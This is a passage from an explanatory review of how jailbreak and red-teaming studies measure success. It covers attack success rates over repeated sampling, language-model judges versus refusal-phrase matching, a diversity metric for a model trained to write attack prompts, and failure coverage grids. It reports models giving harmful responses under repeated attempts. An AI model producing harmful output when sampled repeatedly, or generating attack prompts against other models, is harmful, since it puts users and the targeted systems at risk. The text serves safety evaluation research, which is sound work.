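Papers call the measures in both of the first two rows "attack success rate", although only the second rises with the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Llama 2 on 50 plainly worded harmful requests. A language-model judge found no harmful responses in the main benchmark. When the model gave 100 responses per request, the same judge found at least one harmful response to half of the requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens comparing success rates from different numbers of attempts to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year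 rate.

Using a judge adds uncertainty that numerical limits do not have. For one group of attacks, Nguyen and colleagues report a success rate of 96.0% when they counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model judged the responses. On one model, 31 of 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English. The researchers had no independent labels for the responses, so they could not measure either method's error rate.

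Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured success and diversity together. The study followed a model as it learned to write attack prompts, with eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests at every check. Tava converted the prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated $d_b$, the average distance between the prompts for request $b$. Diversity retention compares these distances after and before training:

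$$ADR = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

In each of three runs, first-attempt success against a fixed target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points by the final check, while diversity had fallen to 61–63% of its starting value. The success rate alone would have shown only the improvement. The researchers looked at interim results before deciding to stop training, which makes the published confidence intervals less reliable, but diversity fell by a similar amount in all three runs.

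This score includes unsuccessful prompts, so it measures the variety of attempts rather than failures. Calculating distances only among successful prompts would come closer to measuring fault coverage. An average distance also penalizes copies less than geometric diversity does. If eight prompts consist of two groups of four identical prompts, the average is still 57% of the distance between the groups, whereas the determinant used in geometric diversity is zero.

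Counting kinds of failure requires defining the kinds first. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) uses a grid of prompt characteristics and records the worst response found in each cell. Its "coverage" is the share of cells the search filled, which was 63.04% for Llama-3-8B and 72.32% for GPT-5-Mini. The search found failures in 370 cells for Llama-3-8B and in none for GPT-5-Mini, so higher coverage does not imply more failures. The percentages fit a grid of 625 cells, which would mean that Llama-3-8B failed in about 94% of the filled cells. The number of failing cells measures how widely failures are spread, but it depends on the grid. Splitting every cell in two could raise the number without any change in the model.
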